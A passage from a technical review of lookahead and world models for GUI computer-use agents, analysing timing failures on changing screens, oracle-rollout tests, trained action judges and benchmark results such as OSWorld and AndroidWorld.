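Lookahead can make the problem worse because the agent spends longer between looking and acting. Suppose that something capable of redirecting a click appears once every ten minutes on average, at random. Over k steps with a gap of Δ seconds each, the probability that at least one such event falls in a gap is

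1 − e^(−kΔ/600)

For 50 steps and a gap of 6.5 seconds, that is about 42%. If lookahead doubles the gap, it rises to 66%.

### Paused and live tests

In most benchmarks, the interface waits for the agent, so they miss failures caused by changes that happen while the agent decides. *One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) runs the same task in three ways. In the paused test, nothing changes while the agent decides. In the replay test, the agent receives changing screenshots, but an action that was correct at the start still counts. In the live test, the action must be correct when the application receives it. One agent succeeded in 96% of replay trials and 29% of live trials, although it received the same screenshots at the same times in both.

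Chen and Wang distinguish four causes of such failures. An agent can miss a change that disappears before its next screenshot, or act on an old screenshot when a newer one is available. The interface can also change after the agent has committed to an action, making that action wrong, or the action can arrive too late. A faster model might fix the last problem, but it won't help an agent that ignores new screenshots.

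The researchers also compared three responses to a change while the agent is deciding. The agent can keep its original action, run the model again, or keep the action and update only details such as the click position. The table gives the number of successes in 100 trials with Qwen3.8-27B.

| Change on the screen | Keep the action | Run the model again | Update the details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target moves at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
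| Target moves at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Target jumps once, then stays still | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Security code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |
| Banner moves the button | 0 | not reported | 100 |

Running the model again takes seconds, so it works only if the screen doesn't change in the meantime. Updating the details takes about a millisecond, but Chen and Wang wrote a separate update method for each task. Updating also can't help when the right action changes, as in their task where a trading signal switches from buy to sell.

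A low score on a changing interface may have causes other than timing. *Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 completed 8.7% of the benchmark's desktop tasks, but finding out how many of the failures were due to timing would require a paused version of the same tasks.

An agent can also take a screenshot too early and capture a half-loaded page. In 468 clicks recorded on slow phones at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, the screen took a median of 6.97 seconds to become ready for the next observation, according to *WaitLens* (2026). A world model trained on screenshots taken too early may learn to predict loading screens instead of the results of clicks.

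### Checking the screen again before clicking

An agent can reduce the risk by taking another screenshot just before it clicks. Xu's check compares the new screenshot with the old one, around the target and across the screen, and looks for new windows. It takes less than 0.1 seconds and stopped the click in all 180 trials where a new window had appeared. But when Xu changed what a web button did without changing its appearance, the check stopped only one of 45 clicks, and that one by chance.

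Jiang and colleagues instead monitor the page's code and layout while the agent decides, and cancel the action if a relevant part has changed. This can detect some changes that a screenshot can't show, but it works only in a browser. Both checks leave a fraction of a second in which the screen can still change.

Xu's check could also raise false alarms, because it stops the agent if more than 0.2% of the pixels outside the target area change. It raised none in 30 ordinary trials, but a video or a rotating advertisement could easily exceed that limit.

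### Unexpected events during a task

An agent that notices an interruption still has to recover from it. *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with AnTrap, a benchmark of 236 phone tasks based on AndroidWorld. AnTrap adds ten kinds of disruption while the agent works, but every task remains possible. Some disruptions are software faults, and others are errors that the researchers introduce into the agent's own behaviour, such as a click in the wrong place.

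The table shows success rates for four of the 16 models and for people. The average covers all the disruptions tested. Each agent had three attempts per task, so success rates would probably be lower with a single attempt.

| | No disruption | Pop-up or other interruption | Frozen screen | Sudden switch to another app | Average with disruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.1% | 94.1% | 93.2% | 92.8% | 93.4% |
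| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.2% | 64.8% | 63.1% | 63.1% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.9% | 61.9% | 63.6% | 61.4% | 63.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.3% | 55.1% | 50.0% | 52.5% | 56.6% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 63.1% | 43.2% | 42.4% | 26.3% | 47.7% |

People were almost unaffected, while the three strongest models in the table lost 8 to 9 points on average. The pop-ups appear in the agent's screenshots, so these losses mainly reflect poor recovery, not clicks that missed because the screen changed after the screenshot.

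Training with disruptions helped agents handle some of them. GUI-Owl-7B's success rate with pop-ups rose from 43.2% to 54.2% after it practised on tasks with pop-ups, compared with 45.3% after practice on ordinary tasks. Success rose less with sudden app switches (from 26.3% to 29.2%) and with loops, in which the agent keeps returning to the same screens (from 35.6% to 36.4%). Gan and colleagues suggest that the agents rely too much on the current screen and too little on earlier events. On a frozen screen, for instance, an agent has to remember that its last few clicks had no effect.

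## Testing whether the agent can use an accurate prediction

An accurate prediction helps only if the agent acts on it correctly. If the judge misgrades the prediction, as could happen in the kettle search, a better world model would not help.

A tester can look for this problem by replacing the world model's predictions with the screens that really follow each action, while leaving the rest of the agent unchanged. A rollout made of such screens is an oracle rollout. The tester then compares success rates in three conditions:

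possible gain = success with oracle rollouts − success without rollouts

cost of errors = success with oracle rollouts − success with predicted rollouts

If replacing the model's predicted screens with the real ones (oracle rollouts) barely improves the agent's performance, prediction error is not the main problem. This conclusion holds only for the proposer and judge used in the test. Oracle rollouts can't help when every proposed action is wrong, and a better judge might use the same screens to choose better actions.

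### Obtaining the real future

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, using 360 desktop tasks from OSWorld-Verified and 169 tasks from ScienceBoard, a benchmark of scientific software. Each agent used a single model as both proposer and judge, either Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen3-VL-32B or the newer Qwen3.8-27B. Only the 32B and 27B models attempted the ScienceBoard tasks.

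The software ran in a virtual machine, whose complete state a program can save and restore. Each step worked as follows:

1. The proposer suggested three actions.
2. The system saved the machine's memory, disk and device state, and restored it in three other virtual machines.
3. Each of these machines executed one of the actions. In longer rollouts, the proposer looked at the new screen and chose the next action, for up to three steps in total.
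4. The judge compared the real screenshots and picked a rollout.
5. The main machine, still in its original state, executed only the first action of that rollout.

The copies included hidden state, which a world model working from screenshots would have to guess. Only 0.97% of 237,709 states differed from what the main machine then showed, mostly because a web page had changed. In one case, an installation took four seconds on the main machine and more than five on the copy.

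The method suits testing better than ordinary use. It needs three extra virtual machines per agent, and restoring a machine can't undo an order placed on a remote website. The longer rollouts may also show states the agent never reaches, because it discards the later actions and proposes new ones at the next step.

### Results without tutorials

The table shows the share of OSWorld tasks that Qwen3-VL-32B completed with a limit of 15 or 50 actions. WebDreamer and R-WoM predict the next screens in text.

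| Judge receives | 15 actions | 50 actions |
|---|---|---|
| No rollouts | 43.8% | 47.4% |
| WebDreamer, one step | 41.4% | 47.0% |
| WebDreamer, two steps | 40.1% | 47.5% |
| R-WoM, one step | 44.2% | 48.2% |
| R-WoM, two steps | 44.9% | 49.4% |
| Oracle rollout, one step | 44.7% | 46.8% |
| Oracle rollout, two steps | 48.0% | 50.6% |

With 15 actions, two real future steps raised success by 4.2 points, or about 15 tasks. WebDreamer's two-step predictions lowered success by 3.7 points compared with using no predictions, so their errors reduced it by 7.9 points relative to the real steps.

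Showing the agent the real result of one step made almost no difference. This may be because many useful actions, such as opening a menu, have no benefit until the following step.

The oracle rollouts differ from the predictions in format as well as accuracy, since the judge receives screenshots instead of text. With 50 actions, R-WoM's one-step text predictions did slightly better than one real screenshot, although the gap is within the variation between runs. A tester could separate the effects of format and accuracy by giving the judge a model's text descriptions of the real screens.

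### Results with tutorials

Nguyen and colleagues then gave the proposer and the judge a tutorial for each task. For 110 of the OSWorld tasks, they used an online tutorial that a person had followed successfully. For all the others, Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the web and wrote one, using the task instruction and the first screenshot.

The next table compares three conditions with tutorials. The text predictions come from a version of R-WoM in which the proposer also receives the tutorial. Ranges cover rollouts of one, two and three steps.

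| Model and tasks | Action limit | No rollouts | Text predictions | Oracle rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, OSWorld | 15 | 42.2% | 34.8–38.6% | 40.7–43.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, OSWorld | 50 | 46.8% | 39.3–40.2% | 43.1–47.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, OSWorld | 15 | 51.7% | 47.2–50.1% | 49.4–51.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, OSWorld | 50 | 57.4% | 51.5–54.0% | 57.5–58.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, OSWorld | 15 | 61.7% | 59.7–63.0% | 62.8–63.8% |
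| Qwen3.8-27B, OSWorld | 50 | 71.0% | 70.2–71.7% | 70.1–72.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, ScienceBoard | varies | 40.2% | 33.7–37.5% | 39.1–42.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, ScienceBoard | varies | 48.3% | 42.6–44.8% | 49.1–49.9% |

None of the models did significantly better with oracle rollouts than with no rollouts. Wrong predictions could still do harm. On ScienceBoard, text predictions lowered success by 2.7 to 6.5 points.

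The tutorials themselves helped much more. For Qwen3-VL-32B with 15 actions, they raised success without rollouts from 43.8% to 51.7%, nearly twice the gain from two real future steps. Most of this gain came from better proposals. Giving the tutorial only to the proposer raised success to 50.2%, while giving it only to the judge raised it to 45.2%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a judge with a tutorial can tell which action is best without seeing its result.

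The results don't rule out a small benefit. On ScienceBoard, Qwen3.8-27B did slightly better with oracle rollouts at each of the three lengths tested. Two of the differences are significant in a test that compares only the totals of each run, but the tests the researchers rely on, which account for variation between tasks, give p-values between 0.11 and 0.20.

The tutorials were also unusually helpful. Gemini's tutorials often name the exact buttons and values a task requires, and in one case Gemini had searched for the task's own files. An agent using a company's internal software without a manual faces conditions closer to those in the first table, where real futures did help.

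### The re-test of R-WoM

When Mei and colleagues tested R-WoM, they did not compare it with a judge that receives the documentation and no predictions.

Nguyen and colleagues added that comparison. As in the original design, the judge had the tutorial and the proposer did not. With 15 actions, Qwen3-VL-32B completed 45.2% of the OSWorld tasks without predictions and between 36.4% and 42.1% with R-WoM's predictions. R-WoM improved when the proposer also had the tutorial, but still did no better than the same agent without predictions.

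The researchers read more than 30 of R-WoM's rollouts and found two main problems. First, the proposer suggested poor actions. Some tasks are impossible, and their tutorials begin with the word "Infeasible". The agent should stop and report this, but the proposer had no tutorial and kept suggesting ways to do the task, so the judge had no correct action to pick. Second, the world model described the next screen wrongly or too vaguely.

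The re-test uses different models and a stricter prompt for the predictions than the original experiment. It also uses a much larger set of tasks, because the roughly 85 OSWorld tasks in the original are not public. Without tutorials, the re-test's version of R-WoM gained 0.4 to 2.0 points over a judge alone, which suggests that it works as intended. The original gains may therefore be real but come mostly from the documentation and the judge. The re-test does not show whether this holds for the Claude models that Mei and colleagues used.

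### Software where real futures helped or hurt

The ScienceBoard averages combine very different results from different programs. In Celestia, a planetarium program, two-step oracle rollouts raised Qwen3-VL-32B's success from 28.3% to 41.4% and Qwen3.8-27B's from 41.4% to 54.5%. In Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, they lowered Qwen3-VL-32B's success from 15.4% to zero and Qwen3.8-27B's from 28.2% to 16.7%. The samples are small, with 33 tasks in Celestia and 26 in Lean, but in each program success changed in the same direction for both models.

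One Celestia task is to travel to Neptune in at most five actions. The tutorial tells the agent to select Neptune in a list and then either press G, double-click or right-click. Pressing G fails because the 3D view doesn't have keyboard focus, and the tutorial omits the click that would give it focus. Without rollouts, the agent pressed G and ran out of actions before trying the alternatives. With oracle rollouts, it tried all three on copies of the machine, found that only the right-click worked, and finished in four actions.

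The losses in Lean are harder to explain. Perhaps the judge can easily detect that a proof has changed but not whether it is closer to complete. Nguyen and colleagues describe a similar problem in the code editor VS Code, where the judge wrongly classified a workspace with unwanted folders as a finished task.

### How agents failed with the real future available

To find out why oracle rollouts didn't help more, the researchers collected 2,116 failed OSWorld runs in which the judge had these rollouts. Gemini 3.8 Flash assigned each run a main cause of failure from nine categories, including wrong tutorials and misplaced clicks.

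The most common problem was that the agent misjudged whether the task was done. It often declared success too early, but it also kept acting after the task was complete. In one task, the user asked it to reopen the last closed browser tab, and the agent pressed Ctrl+Shift+T, which does this. The judge could then have chosen to finish, but it picked the same shortcut again, on the grounds that finishing "does nothing and is not useful".

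The test's design may contribute to this mistake. Every action except finishing comes with a screenshot of its result. The judge has to assess the decision to finish from the current screen, which may make finishing look less productive than an unnecessary click.

The second most common problem was that the judge failed to identify which action made progress. In one run, the agent was looking for the setting that controls the minimum number of undo steps. The judge chose to scroll again, even though earlier scrolling hadn't revealed the setting and the real future screen showed that more scrolling wouldn't either.

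In another, less clear example, the agent had to record award-winning papers from 2019 to 2022. Instead of searching for more papers, the judge returned to a spreadsheet that contained only the 2022 entry. The researchers classify this as a failure to recognise progress. But according to the judge's reasoning, the search had failed on the copied machine, so rejecting that particular search may have been sensible.

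The order of the categories also depends on the labelling rules. The researchers instructed Gemini to choose the latest decisive cause, and to prefer the task-completion category whenever the agent wrongly declared success near the end. If an agent edited the wrong cell early and later reported that it had finished, the run would probably count as a failure to recognise completion. Gemini agreed with the researchers' labels 90% of the time, but on the same examples the researchers had used to develop the categories. The analysis is good evidence that these mistakes happen often, but weaker evidence that they are the first thing to go wrong in a run.

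### When the agent decides whether to simulate

The agents above receive rollouts whenever they have several actions to compare. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026), the agent could instead choose at each turn whether to act or first simulate an action with the world model.

Four of the tasks required the agent to act: crossing a frozen lake on a grid, pushing boxes in the puzzle game Sokoban, finding objects in 3D rooms and controlling a robot arm. The other four were sets of questions about pictures. The results show how models treat a simulator in general, but they may not apply to software because these were not mainly GUI tasks.

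In the action tasks, the world model was a copy of the environment, so its predictions were accurate. For the picture questions, the world model was Wan2.1, a video generator whose images sometimes contained errors.

Many of the nine models rarely used the simulator. GPT-5 used it at least once in 21% of the action tasks and never for the picture questions. Llama 4 Maverick used it in nearly all of the action tasks and for 37% of the picture questions. Access to the simulator lowered average success in the action tasks for six models, by up to 8 percentage points, and raised it for two by 1 or 2 points. Accuracy on the picture questions hardly changed.

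The researchers also instructed the agents to simulate before every action. GPT-5's success in the action tasks fell from 47% to 38%, and GPT-4o-mini's from 27% to 4%. Part of this drop probably comes from the turn limit, since each task allowed 15 turns and each simulation used one. GPT-4o-mini averaged 12.3 simulations per task, which left it few turns to act. A fairer test would limit only the real actions.

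Qian and colleagues also compared each task with and without access to the simulator to count how often it seemed to help or hurt. On the frozen lake, GPT-5 solved 18.8% of the tasks only with access and 6.2% only without it. In the 3D rooms, GPT-4o solved 12.7% only with access and 17.3% only without it.

But many of these changes can't be effects of simulation. Qwen2.5-VL-72B used the simulator in only about one in 300 of the 3D-room tasks, yet its result changed in 31% of them, with gains and losses nearly equal. Nearly all of those changes must come from the different instructions or from ordinary variation between runs, since the researchers ran each task only once per condition. A tester should repeat every run and separately analyse the tasks in which the agent used the simulator.

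GPT-4o assigned the main reasons for success and failure, and agreed with human labels in 49 of 60 cases. Qian and colleagues sort the failures into three groups:

- *Choosing what to simulate.* The agent skips a useful simulation, runs an unnecessary one or describes it unclearly.
- *Interpreting the result.* The agent misreads the predicted scene, or an ambiguous scene adds to its confusion.
- *Acting on the result.* The agent keeps making new plans or repeats the same action without getting closer to the goal.

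Problems with acting were most prominent in the action tasks, and problems with interpretation were most prominent in the picture questions. Agents also tended to simulate a single guess to confirm it. The researchers recommend simulating several alternatives and comparing them. GUI agents that use lookahead already do this, but the desktop results suggest that a judge can still choose badly even when the simulations are accurate.

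Both studies leave out many current models. Nguyen and colleagues tested only the Qwen family, and Qian and colleagues tested no Claude or Gemini models and nothing newer than GPT-5. Neither group trained its models to use predictions, so more capable or specially trained agents might benefit more from them.

### Training an agent to use predictions

In *WM-R1*, Han and Qian (2026; not the Qian cited earlier) tried such training with two phone agents, based on the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL. The agents practised on screens predicted by Code2World and could also request a prediction while reasoning about their next action. In one example, the agent simulated a click on a search bar, and the predicted screen didn't change. It concluded that it had aimed too far to the right, simulated a click further left and then executed that click.

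The training used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. The reward was

R = R_success + 0.5 · R_length + 0.1 · R_calls

The first term rewards completing the task, and the second discourages unnecessary steps. The third, R_calls, depends on how often the agent called the world model, compared with the average of eight attempts at the same task. A successful attempt gets 0.75 if it made half the average number of calls and 0.1 if it made twice the average. A failed attempt gets −0.55 with half the average and −0.1 with twice the average. R_calls is therefore highest when the agent succeeds with few calls and lowest when it fails with few calls.

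The table shows the share of AndroidWorld tasks each agent completed. UI-R1 is another agent trained with reinforcement learning, but without a world model.

| Agent | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, no extra training | 15.2% | 22.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL with Code2World during the test only | 20.6% | 28.7% |
| UI-R1 | 18.6% | 30.8% |
| WM-R1 | 29.5% | 39.8% |

During training, the number of world-model calls per attempt fell from about 4.2 to 1.8 while the average reward rose. Han and Qian interpret this as the agent learning to simulate only when it is unsure. They may be right, but successful attempts also earned a higher reward if they used fewer calls, so the number could have fallen even if the agent hadn't learned when a prediction is useful.

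It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from using predictions. WM-R1 was trained on 2,000 tasks, so it may simply have become better at choosing actions. When the researchers removed parts of the method one at a time, the larger agent's success rate fell by 5.2 points without written reasoning and by 2.6 without the reward for calls. But they did not test the trained agent with the world model switched off. If it still completed about 40% of the tasks, the gain would come from training on tasks rather than from using predictions. Testing it with oracle rollouts as well would show whether training had made it better at using an accurate prediction.

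## Measuring whether predictions improve the choice of action

Papers on lookahead usually report how many more tasks an agent completes with a world model than without one. But the agent with the world model usually also gets several candidate actions, a judge to compare them and more computing time, any of which could raise its success rate. To measure what the predictions contribute, a tester needs to compare this agent with one whose judge scores the same candidates without predictions.

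### Reported gains from lookahead

WebDreamer's 2024 results are an early example. Gu and colleagues tested three world models: GPT-4o, Qwen2-VL-7B without extra training, and Dreamer-7B, which they made by training Qwen2-VL-7B to predict web pages. The table gives the share of tasks completed with each model.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Reactive agent | GPT-4o | Qwen2-VL-7B | Dreamer-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
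| VisualWebArena | 233 | 17.6% | 23.6% | 17.2% | 21.9% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 100 | 26.0% | 37.0% | 31.0% | 35.0% |
| Mind2Web-Live | 104 | 20.2% | 25.0% | 19.2% | 24.0% |

With GPT-4o as the world model, success rose by about 5 to 11 points. Even the untrained Qwen2-VL-7B added 5 points on Online-Mind2Web, although it slightly lowered success on the other two benchmarks. That 5-point gain is five tasks out of 100, which could be chance, but part of it may come simply from having a judge.

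Gu and colleagues tested this possibility on VisualWebArena's shopping tasks by removing the predictions and asking the judge to score each candidate action directly. This version did slightly better than the reactive agent but much worse than WebDreamer, so the predictions seem to have mattered. However, the judge had no training in ranking actions. If GPT-4o also made the predictions in this test, as it did in the main results, they contained no knowledge that the judge lacked. Writing out the likely result may have helped only by letting GPT-4o reason before it gave a score.

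WebDreamer has to execute one of its candidate actions even when they all look bad. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces WAC, an agent that can revise its own candidates before executing one. When the proposer seems to need help, the world model suggests a next step in words. The proposer then suggests actions, the world model predicts their results, and the judge scores each action 0, 0.5 or 1 and gives a reason. If no score is high enough, the proposer receives the reasons and tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

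With Qwen3-VL-Plus, WAC completed 24.5% of the tasks on VisualWebArena, while WebDreamer and a reactive agent each completed 22.7%. On Online-Mind2Web, WAC completed 16.0%, WebDreamer 14.7% and the reactive agent 12.7%. WAC's lead over WebDreamer is about four tasks on each benchmark, out of 233 on VisualWebArena and 300 on Online-Mind2Web.

Shen and colleagues also added the parts one at a time on 56 tasks from a classified-ads site. The reactive agent completed 17 tasks and WebDreamer completed 18, which rose to 19 with correction and 20 with advice from the world model. Lookahead helped more with another model, GLM-4.5v, which completed 12 of the same tasks alone, 19 with WebDreamer and 21 with WAC. But the researchers did not test a judge that rejects actions and explains why without seeing any predictions, so the gains could come from the second attempt rather than the predictions.

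Zheng and colleagues tested Code2World live on AndroidWorld and report that it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate from 41.4% to 50.9%, a gain of about 11 of the 116 tasks. Using an untrained Qwen3-VL-8B as the world model added only 1.2 points, while the same model after a first round of training raised the success rate to 47.5%.

So better predictions led to better choices than worse ones did, but this doesn't show that good predictions are better than none. Suppose the judge alone would have reached 50%. Then the untrained model's predictions lowered the agent's score by about 7 points, and Code2World's raised it by less than 1. The published results fit this case as well as one in which the whole gain came from Code2World's predictions.

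### Choosing among three actions without predictions

When Xu and colleagues compared prediction formats on recorded phone screens, they included a control in which the agent sampled three actions and picked the one it judged best without predictions. The table gives the share of steps on which the chosen action matched the recording. The last column gives the share on which at least one of the three actions matched, which is the highest score any method of choosing among them could achieve.

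| Agent | Single action | Best of three, no predictions | Best of three, predictions as code | Any of three matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-UI-8B | 64.4% | 62.7% | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.6% | 66.4% | 67.6% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.4% | 70.9% | 74.7% | 75.2% |

Choosing among three actions without predictions had little effect, except that it made MAI-UI-8B worse. Adding predictions improved results by 1 to 4 points over choosing without them, so predictions helped these judges somewhat.

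The last column also shows that a perfect judge would add only 3 points for Qwen3-VL-8B. This is partly because the model tends to propose the same action repeatedly. Xu and colleagues measured this repetition with entropy, which is zero when a model always gives the same answer. Qwen3-VL-8B's average entropy was 0.08 on AndroidControl, a dataset of recorded phone tasks, and 0.34 on a test of calling software tools.

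### A definition of decision value

None of these judges had learned to rank actions. Tang and colleagues argue that predictions should have to beat one that has. They define the decision value of a world model W as

DV(W | E) = M(E′, W) − M(E)

E is a judge that scores each candidate action using the user's goal and the current screen. E′ is trained the same way but also receives W's prediction of the next screen. M can be any measure of how well the agent chooses actions, such as its task success rate.

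Suppose an agent completes 40% of its tasks alone, 50% with lookahead, and 49% with a trained judge that receives no predictions. If the judge in the lookahead system had the same training, the decision value of the predictions is 1 percentage point, although the whole system gained 10.

A prediction's decision value depends on the judge as well as the world model, so even an accurate prediction can have none. In the kettle search, a judge that has learned to check for leftover text can use the current screen to reject typing into the full box. Accurately predicting that the results page will be empty would then add nothing. The same prediction could be valuable to a judge that misses the leftover text.

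### Three judges with the same predictions

Tang and colleagues first tested how much the judge matters. For each of 3,000 recorded steps from AndroidControl, Qwen2.5-VL-7B proposed up to three actions and Code2World predicted their results. The researchers gave the same saved actions and predictions to three judges. Qwen's top choice matched the recorded action on 43.8% of steps, and at least one of its proposed actions matched on 56.1%.

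| Judge | Change in matches (points) | Steps repaired | Steps spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −1.4 | about 65 | about 107 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +1.7 | about 190 | about 140 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +2.5 | about 220 | about 146 |

A step counts as repaired if the judge replaced an action that didn't match the recording with one that did, and as spoiled if it did the reverse. Tang and colleagues report the total for each judge, from which the two numbers follow. For Opus, 366 steps changed between matching and not matching, and the net gain was 2.5% of 3,000:

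repaired + spoiled = 366

repaired − spoiled = 75

Adding the two equations gives about 220 repaired steps and 146 spoiled ones. Opus overruled the proposer on 797 steps, and on the other 431 the change did not affect the match. Opus was the best judge, and it spoiled about two steps for every three it repaired.

Opus's gain fell from 2.5 to 1.2 points when it received the same predicted screens as accessibility trees or plain text instead of code.

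The researchers looked for a signal that an agent could use to judge in advance which changes to trust. They scored each candidate by its AUROC, which here is the probability that a random repaired step ranks above a random spoiled one, so guessing gives 0.5. The world model's confidence reached only 0.53 with Opus and 0.58 with Sonnet. The best signal, at 0.75 with Opus, was how closely the predictions resembled the screen that followed the recorded action, but an agent doesn't have that screen before it acts. This signal is also partly circular, because an accurate prediction for the recorded action should resemble that screen anyway.

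### A judge that learns from recorded actions

Tang and colleagues then trained a judge of their own, called Direct Action Ranking. It is a version of Qwen3-VL-8B that gives each candidate a single score without predicting a screen. The training set had 26,365 recorded steps, and a candidate counted as correct if it matched what the person had done. The judge learned to minimise

L = L_rank + 0.5 · L_match

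The first term compares the candidates for one screen and is low when the matching action scores highest. The second term evaluates each candidate separately, so the judge also learns from steps where every candidate was wrong.

The trained judge raised the share of matching choices from 43.8% to 50.1%, while Opus with predictions reached 46.3%. When a matching action was available, the judge picked it about nine times in ten. Its AUROC for telling matching from non-matching candidates was 0.957, compared with 0.775 for the proposer's confidence.

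To measure decision value, the researchers trained a second judge on the same candidates and labels but also gave it Code2World's predictions. For candidates from two different proposers, the predictions changed the AUROC by −0.0003 and +0.0005, with an uncertainty of at most 0.004 in each case.

This is good evidence that the predictions barely improved the ranking of recorded actions. It is weaker evidence about task completion, because small changes in AUROC can accompany larger changes in success rate. When Tang and colleagues removed the second training term, AUROC fell by only 0.023, but the agent's success rate on AndroidWorld fell by 6 points.

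The result also applies to Code2World's predictions, including their errors. The second judge may have learned to ignore the predictions because they were unreliable. Recordings contain the real next screen only for the action the person took, so testing perfect predictions would require executing every candidate action, as in oracle rollouts.

The same recorded actions could instead train the proposer. Training Qwen3-VL-32B on all 26,365 examples raised the share of steps where its first choice matched the recording from 61.4% to 65.4%. But it also reduced the average number of different actions proposed per step from 2.7 to 1.3, which left the judge less to choose from. The trained judge still added 2.7 points.

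### Results on complete tasks

On AndroidWorld, the trained judge chose actions for three proposers, none of which were used in its training. The researchers compared this with lookahead using Code2World, where either a separate judge or the proposer itself chose the action. The table gives the share of 116 tasks completed, averaged over three runs.

| Proposer | Its top choice | Lookahead, separate judge | Lookahead, proposer as judge | Trained judge, no predictions |
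|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.1% | 25.3% | 23.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 23.9% | 27.6% | 28.4% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 40.8% | 42.2% | 40.8% | 46.6% |

The trained judge did best with every proposer. Replacing Code2World with gWorld, the phone world model by Koh and colleagues, changed lookahead's success by between −0.5 and +4.3 points, which wasn't enough to match the trained judge.

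The evidence is weakest for the strongest proposer. With that proposer, the trained judge outscored the separate lookahead judge by 4.3 points (p = 0.049), but the researchers did not correct for making nine such comparisons. An interval for this difference that accounts for repeated runs of the same tasks extends down to zero.

The proposers were also weak on their own. Qwen3-VL-8B completed 23.9% of the tasks here when it chose its own actions and 35.3% with the trained judge. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, which used a different set-up, it completed 40.1% by choosing its own actions. A better set-up might leave less room for any judge to improve the results.

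This comparison shows that an agent can gain more from a trained judge than from lookahead. It doesn't measure decision value, because one judge was trained on recorded actions and the others had only instructions. To measure decision value on complete tasks, a tester would also have to run the trained judge that receives predictions.

Tang and colleagues next tested 488 recorded steps from 14 Korean phone apps that were not in the trained judge's training data. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the proposer, AUROC was 0.911 for the trained judge, 0.836 for the proposer's own confidence and 0.687 for the best lookahead set-up. Lookahead ranked actions worse than the proposer's confidence with all three proposers, both world models and both kinds of judge.

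AUROC compares candidates from different screens, but an agent only has to choose among candidates for the same screen. A judge that gives high scores to everything in one app and low scores in another would have a poor AUROC even if it picked the right action each time. The share of correct choices would be a fairer test here.

### The exception on MiniWob

Lookahead did better on MiniWob, a collection of small web exercises such as filling in a form or clicking a particular button. For these exercises, the researchers used a judge they had trained on recordings from websites.

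| Proposer | Its top choice | Lookahead, separate judge | Lookahead, proposer as judge | Trained judge, no predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28.5% | 38.9% | 34.5% | 32.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 43.5% | 40.8% | 39.1% | 44.4% |

With Qwen3-VL-8B, lookahead scored almost 7 points higher than the trained judge. The difference was largest on exercises with text (48% against 27%) and forms (32% against 18%). One possible reason is that the trained judge had learned from ordinary websites, which look quite different from these exercises, while the lookahead judge was a general-purpose model.

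Lookahead also scored 0% on every exercise that involved dates, with both proposers and both kinds of judge, although the proposers' top choices succeeded 85% and 90% of the time. Tang and colleagues give no reason. A fault common to all four set-ups seems more likely than poor judgement alone, which would probably have let a few correct actions through, especially since the system is supposed to keep the proposer's choice when its confidence is high. The world model may have drawn calendars wrongly, or the program may have failed to pass dates on correctly. Technical errors counted as failed tasks in the AndroidWorld runs, and if the same rule applied on MiniWob, a crash would have been scored the same as a bad choice.

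Checking the logs could show which component caused a failure. If the right action was among the candidates but its predicted screen showed the wrong date, the error is in the world model. If the prediction was right but the action scored low, the error is in the judge. If the agent chose the right action and the task still failed, the error is in the software that carries out the action.

The answer could change the overall result. With Qwen3-VL-235B, lookahead scored 2.7 points lower than the proposer's top choice. If only three of the 98 exercises involve dates, the zeros account for the whole difference.

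### Limits of the evidence

The decision-value test covers only single-step predictions. Nguyen and colleagues found that seeing the real screens two steps ahead helped an agent that had no tutorial, while seeing one step ahead made almost no difference. Longer predictions might therefore have decision value even when single-step predictions have none. But looking further ahead didn't help with Code2World's predictions. Opus gained 2.5 points over the proposer with one step, 1.8 with two and 1.9 with three.

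The tests on recordings also count only the recorded person's action as correct. If the person scrolled down to find a shop's returns policy and the agent chose the search box, the agent's choice counts as wrong. Opus may therefore have done no harm on some of the 146 steps it was counted as spoiling. This scoring also favours the trained judge, which learned to imitate such recordings. AndroidWorld avoids this problem because it checks whether the task is complete, however the agent got there.

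Predictions can also help during training, even if the agent makes none when it acts. Yu and colleagues built a judge with two outputs. One scores candidate actions, and the other predicts a vector that summarises the next screen. Training rewards predictions that are close to the vector of the real next screen and far from that of the current one. The two outputs share most of the model's weights, so learning to predict can change how the judge scores actions.

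After training, the researchers removed the judge's output that predicts the next screen. In relative terms, their agents completed up to 47.0% more live phone tasks than the same agents without a world model, and up to 40.6% more than agents whose world models generate screens. The judge also took up to 98.9% less time than those world models. The contribution of prediction is the difference between this judge and an identical one trained only to score actions.

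### Why the best-looking prediction is often too good

When an agent chooses the action with the highest predicted score, that score tends to be too high, even if the scores are right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this problem for business decisions, but it applies to any agent that chooses by comparing uncertain forecasts.

Suppose three actions are equally good, each with a true value of 0. The judge's score for each is off by a random error that follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each score is as likely to be too high as too low. But the agent picks the highest of the three, which is usually one with a positive error. For n candidates, the expected value of the highest score is

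n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

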